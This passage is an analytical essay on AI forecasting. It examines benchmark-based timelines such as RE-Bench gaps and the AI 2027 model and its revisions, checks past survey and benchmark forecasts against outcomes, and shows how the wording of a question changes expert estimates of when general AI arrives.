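The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland expected a system that had just saturated RE-Bench to complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and he set the target at about 89 hours. These figures are the logarithmic midpoints of his ranges, 0.5 to 15 hours and 8 to 1,000 hours. Getting from the first to the second takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling, which is close to the 18 months that the full simulation gave. His 80% range for this gap was 2 to 144 months.

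The estimates for other gaps rest on much less evidence. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that taking away the model's chance to submit the best of several attempts would set it back by 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because reaching the earlier milestones would already have solved part of the problem. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and got 0.8 to 45 months, with a midpoint of 6. Multiplying the midpoints of his three ranges gives about 4. The difference is trivial compared with the width of the range, but it shows how informal these inputs were.

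#### Criticisms and revisions

FutureSearch roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench saturation, but its account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, disputes how long it would then take to build a system that can do the job. Under this method, the company's median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Further RE-Bench scores would not resolve this gap of up to five years, because the disagreement is about what happens after saturation.

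A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to listing gaps because people have poor intuitions about what a job requires and discover new gaps once machines have crossed the old ones, as happened with chess. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is, though the history should still be a warning. The table includes a row for missed gaps, but nobody can measure a gap they haven't thought of, and the estimates differ widely. Jurkovic allowed three months and FutureSearch nearly fifteen.

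Lifland and Jurkovic also found a mistake in their own program. It was supposed to interpolate the extra speed that AI gives to research, and instead interpolated the total speed. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway through, the intended formula gives

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

while the program used $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$. Progress in the middle of the forecast was therefore much too fast, and the median date came out about nine months too early. They disclosed this in December 2025.

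Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest change, which added eight months, was to allow for diminishing returns, so that each further step in software takes more research than the one before. He had learned nothing new about RE-Bench scores in those weeks that would explain the 15-month delay.

In December 2025 the *AI 2027* team published a rebuilt model. By *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each forecaster was weighting three ways of estimating when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, and the model combined them. The team had also added a simpler three-parameter forecast based on how much AI already speeds up the work. This speedup is closer than a test score to what the team wants to predict, but it is harder to measure. The team states that its dates assume AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible,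 so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates too early.

### How far should one result move the date?

A saturated test sets a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model scores at the ceiling, and neither leaked answers nor shortcuts explain the score, it is at least as good at the tested tasks as the test can measure, and might be slightly or vastly better. A forecaster can then rule out any scenario in which machines first acquire that skill later.

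How much the date should move depends on what the forecaster expected. A forecaster who extended the ClockBench line from 13.3% expected 87% in September 2026, so the actual score of 66.7% is a reason to push the date back. A line through the March and September scores gives November 2027 instead of October 2026. A forecaster who started from 32.8% expected 68% and has to move the date by only two months.

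Bayes' rule applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2030. She also thinks that a certain benchmark has a 90% chance of saturating this year if AI is that close, and an 80% chance if it isn't. When the benchmark saturates, her estimate should become

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

Saturation barely changes her estimate, because she expected it either way. If she had given the benchmark only a 30% chance of saturating in the slower case, her estimate would rise to 75%. In the original example, a failure to saturate would have changed her estimate more than saturation did, lowering it to 33%.

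Beating a benchmark shouldn't shorten a forecast that already assumed it would be beaten by then. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, if RE-Bench saturates six months earlier than expected, the superhuman coder also arrives about six months earlier. A larger change would need evidence that the gaps between saturation and the superhuman coder will also take less time to close, such as models succeeding on large codebases or without ready-made tests.

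## How have forecasts based on benchmarks fared?

Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, sometimes by several years, though some recent forecasts were close. By most definitions, machines have not reached general capability, so nobody can yet check forecasts of when they will. Those forecasts have moved both earlier and later as machines have beaten one test after another.

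### Milestones from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when 32 AI milestones would become feasible. The survey ran in May and June 2016, half a year after ResNet won the ImageNet contest. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly reached. Because a feasible milestone could still take a year to build, he compared the results with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

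| Milestone | Even chance of being feasible by | Reached by February 2023? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | early 2024 | yes | early |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | early 2028 | yes | early |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object into groups | late 2020 | yes | roughly on time |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | mid-2025 | no | not yet due |
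| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | late 2025 | no | not yet due |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | mid-2019 | no | late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | early 2022 | no | just overdue |

The date for sorting pictures comes from Levermore's list, and the others come from Grace and colleagues, who averaged the answers differently. Levermore's figures give 2026 for transcription, so machines reached that milestone earlier than either source forecast. The milestone requires only a typical person's accuracy, which is easier to match than that of the careful transcribers in IBM's test.

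Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and he estimates that the researchers expected about 9. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21, which Levermore calls fairly good. But a forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored about the same, since $0.31 \times 0.69 \approx 0.21$. The researchers were good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach, which was not obvious in 2016, but less good at predicting which ones. Of the eight milestones they gave at least a 50% chance, four had happened, compared with six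 of the other 24.

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and programming and more slowly in games and robotics. Some of his verdicts are debatable. He marked the milestone of beating professional testers on all Atari games as unmet, but *Atari early*, an earlier post by AI Impacts, had counted it as met ahead of time. Both count the Angry Birds milestone as late. According to the post, the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better.

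The largest errors may turn out to be in mathematics. The researchers expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in about 2050, and to prove publishable theorems routinely in about 2059. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) suggests that the second date may be far too late. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and she thought her prediction had clearly failed. She found the case more ambiguous on a closer look, but her doubt was about what AI could do in 2026, more than thirty years before the survey's date.

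### Predicting the score itself

Forecasts of benchmark scores are relatively easy to check. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. The best score on one of them, a set of competition problems called MATH, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high. By mid-2022 the best score was already 50.3%. Steinhardt wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that progress had been "much faster than predicted".

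On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected a score of 57% by mid-2022. The result was 68%, which they had considered very unlikely. They did better on the two vision tests, one with adversarial images and the other with short videos of people handling objects. Those results were somewhat surprising but within the plausible range.

Two participants' comments on *AI forecasting one year in* suggest partial explanations for the errors. The contest's software limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. One participant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The other recalled that the only MATH scores available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had been tested without the later technique of having a model write out its reasoning. A forecaster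 extending those scores could not have known how much that technique would add. Both tests measure language models, so the two large errors probably share a cause and are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be.

In July 2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023. This time, the results on both MATH and MMLU were close to the middle of what he expected. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result was at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th.

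The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI. It asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as experts had on MATH and MMLU in its earlier work.

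The table compares median forecasts with outcomes. The three forecasts for 2025 come from a separate survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52% in 2025 | 50.3% in mid-2022 |
| MMLU | 57% in mid-2022 | 68% |
| FrontierMath | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
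| Cybench (computer security) | 62% in 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 | at least 33% |

Epoch AI considers the 2025 forecasts mostly good. They were about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld forecast looked better until Epoch AI corrected the recorded outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. Still, a median forecast should be too high about as often as too low, and every large error in the table is in the same direction. The table may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly.

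Forecasts of time horizons have also looked too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the January forecast of the 50% horizon already looked too low by early March. The horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. On 8 May, before the survey ended, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as in METR's earlier data, it was around three hours, and one model had already made most of the progress the panel expected by December.

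### Dates for general capability

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times. The survey's main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. The table also includes two other surveys that use somewhat different definitions.

| Asked in | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
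|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers, another survey | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The date researchers forecast for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although models passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE in those years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave earlier dates than before for several near-term milestones but held much the same views about human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast then moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

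Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. There may also be a bias the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

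The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a later date, 2050, although it answered later and its definition leaves out physical work. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree it had at 80%. The panel's answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of that 80%. The different dates may reflect different people and questions, so they don't show that experts became more sceptical between 2024 and 2026.

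Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later. The question requires a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and resolve ambiguous pronouns 90% of the time. The system must also do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers who train on much of the web can't easily prove they stayed under that limit, however good their models are at mathematics, and somebody has to run all four tests on the same system.

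A forecast date can move later even if the forecaster hasn't become more pessimistic. Suppose she thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened yet, and her median wait is three years. If a year passes without the event and she learns nothing else, her median wait is still three years, so her forecast date is now a year later.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. In 2016 the researchers put it 77 years later. In the December 2024 survey they gave 2098, still 56 years after their date for all tasks. One contributor to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that costs, laws and people's preferences could justify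 a slightly later date. But these factors would delay the use of machines, and the question was only about when machines could do the work.

Asking for a probability instead of a date also changes the answer. In 2016, researchers who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer because nobody knows which is more accurate. Where the researchers had studied made an even bigger difference. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

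The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had developed as in a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the original report mistakenly presented as the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though none of them expected it to be the most common choice. The institute changed the wording after a critic pointed out the error, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

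### The grading of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives dated predictions for many quantities, so its team can compare them with events. AI develops faster in the scenario than most of the team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a team member, suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning a one-in-five chance that AI would develop at least that quickly. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply, was 2028.

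In an earlier grading, the team estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of that figure. The leading company's revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was at only 17%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also put the full automation of coding later than the team's earlier model had, by about three to five years, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. It also acknowledged that forecasts based on time horizons have "huge weaknesses", one being that an AI might not be able to automate coding at any finite horizon.

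In November 2026 the forecasts changed abruptly. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. The figure fits a calculation in which AI accounts for 80% of one doubling:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

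They conclude that the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 2.4. Better measurements could therefore change the grading considerably. The grading also rests on a different estimate of uplift from the earlier 17%, so we can't compare the two figures to find how much uplift grew in between.

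Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the team's forecasters now expect that stage in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described their faster progress.

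Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

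### Two readings of the record

Many people who expect general capability soon argue that experts whose forecasts of test results were too cautious are probably too cautious about AGI as well. AI Impacts' surveys give this some support, because their forecast date moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight and a half years. Forecasters who use all the evidence they have should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. If their dates keep moving earlier, they probably should have chosen earlier ones. However, two large consecutive revisions are weak evidence of such a pattern, and Levermore found no research on whether people who forecast near-term AI progress well also forecast distant events well.

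Sceptics can accept every underestimate in the table and draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone in 2021 thought that a machine would need general reasoning to solve half of the MATH problems, and expected one to do so in 2025. When it happened in 2022, she could bring her date for general capability forward by three years, or she could decide that MATH requires less general reasoning than she had thought and keep her date. She can't tell from the score which is right. Her choice depends on how hard she thinks the untested parts of human work are. The delays to laundry robots and Hinton's mistimed forecast about radiologists are reasons to expect those parts to be difficult.

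In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tests benchmark-based forecasts against data from inside OpenAI and Google on how people use AI at work. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's chart would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

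Naam and METR may both be right. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the only company METR's new estimate covers, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. They also measure different things. If AI did half of a research team's work in almost no time, in many short pieces that people checked and joined together, the team could work almost twice as fast without any system completing a long task alone.
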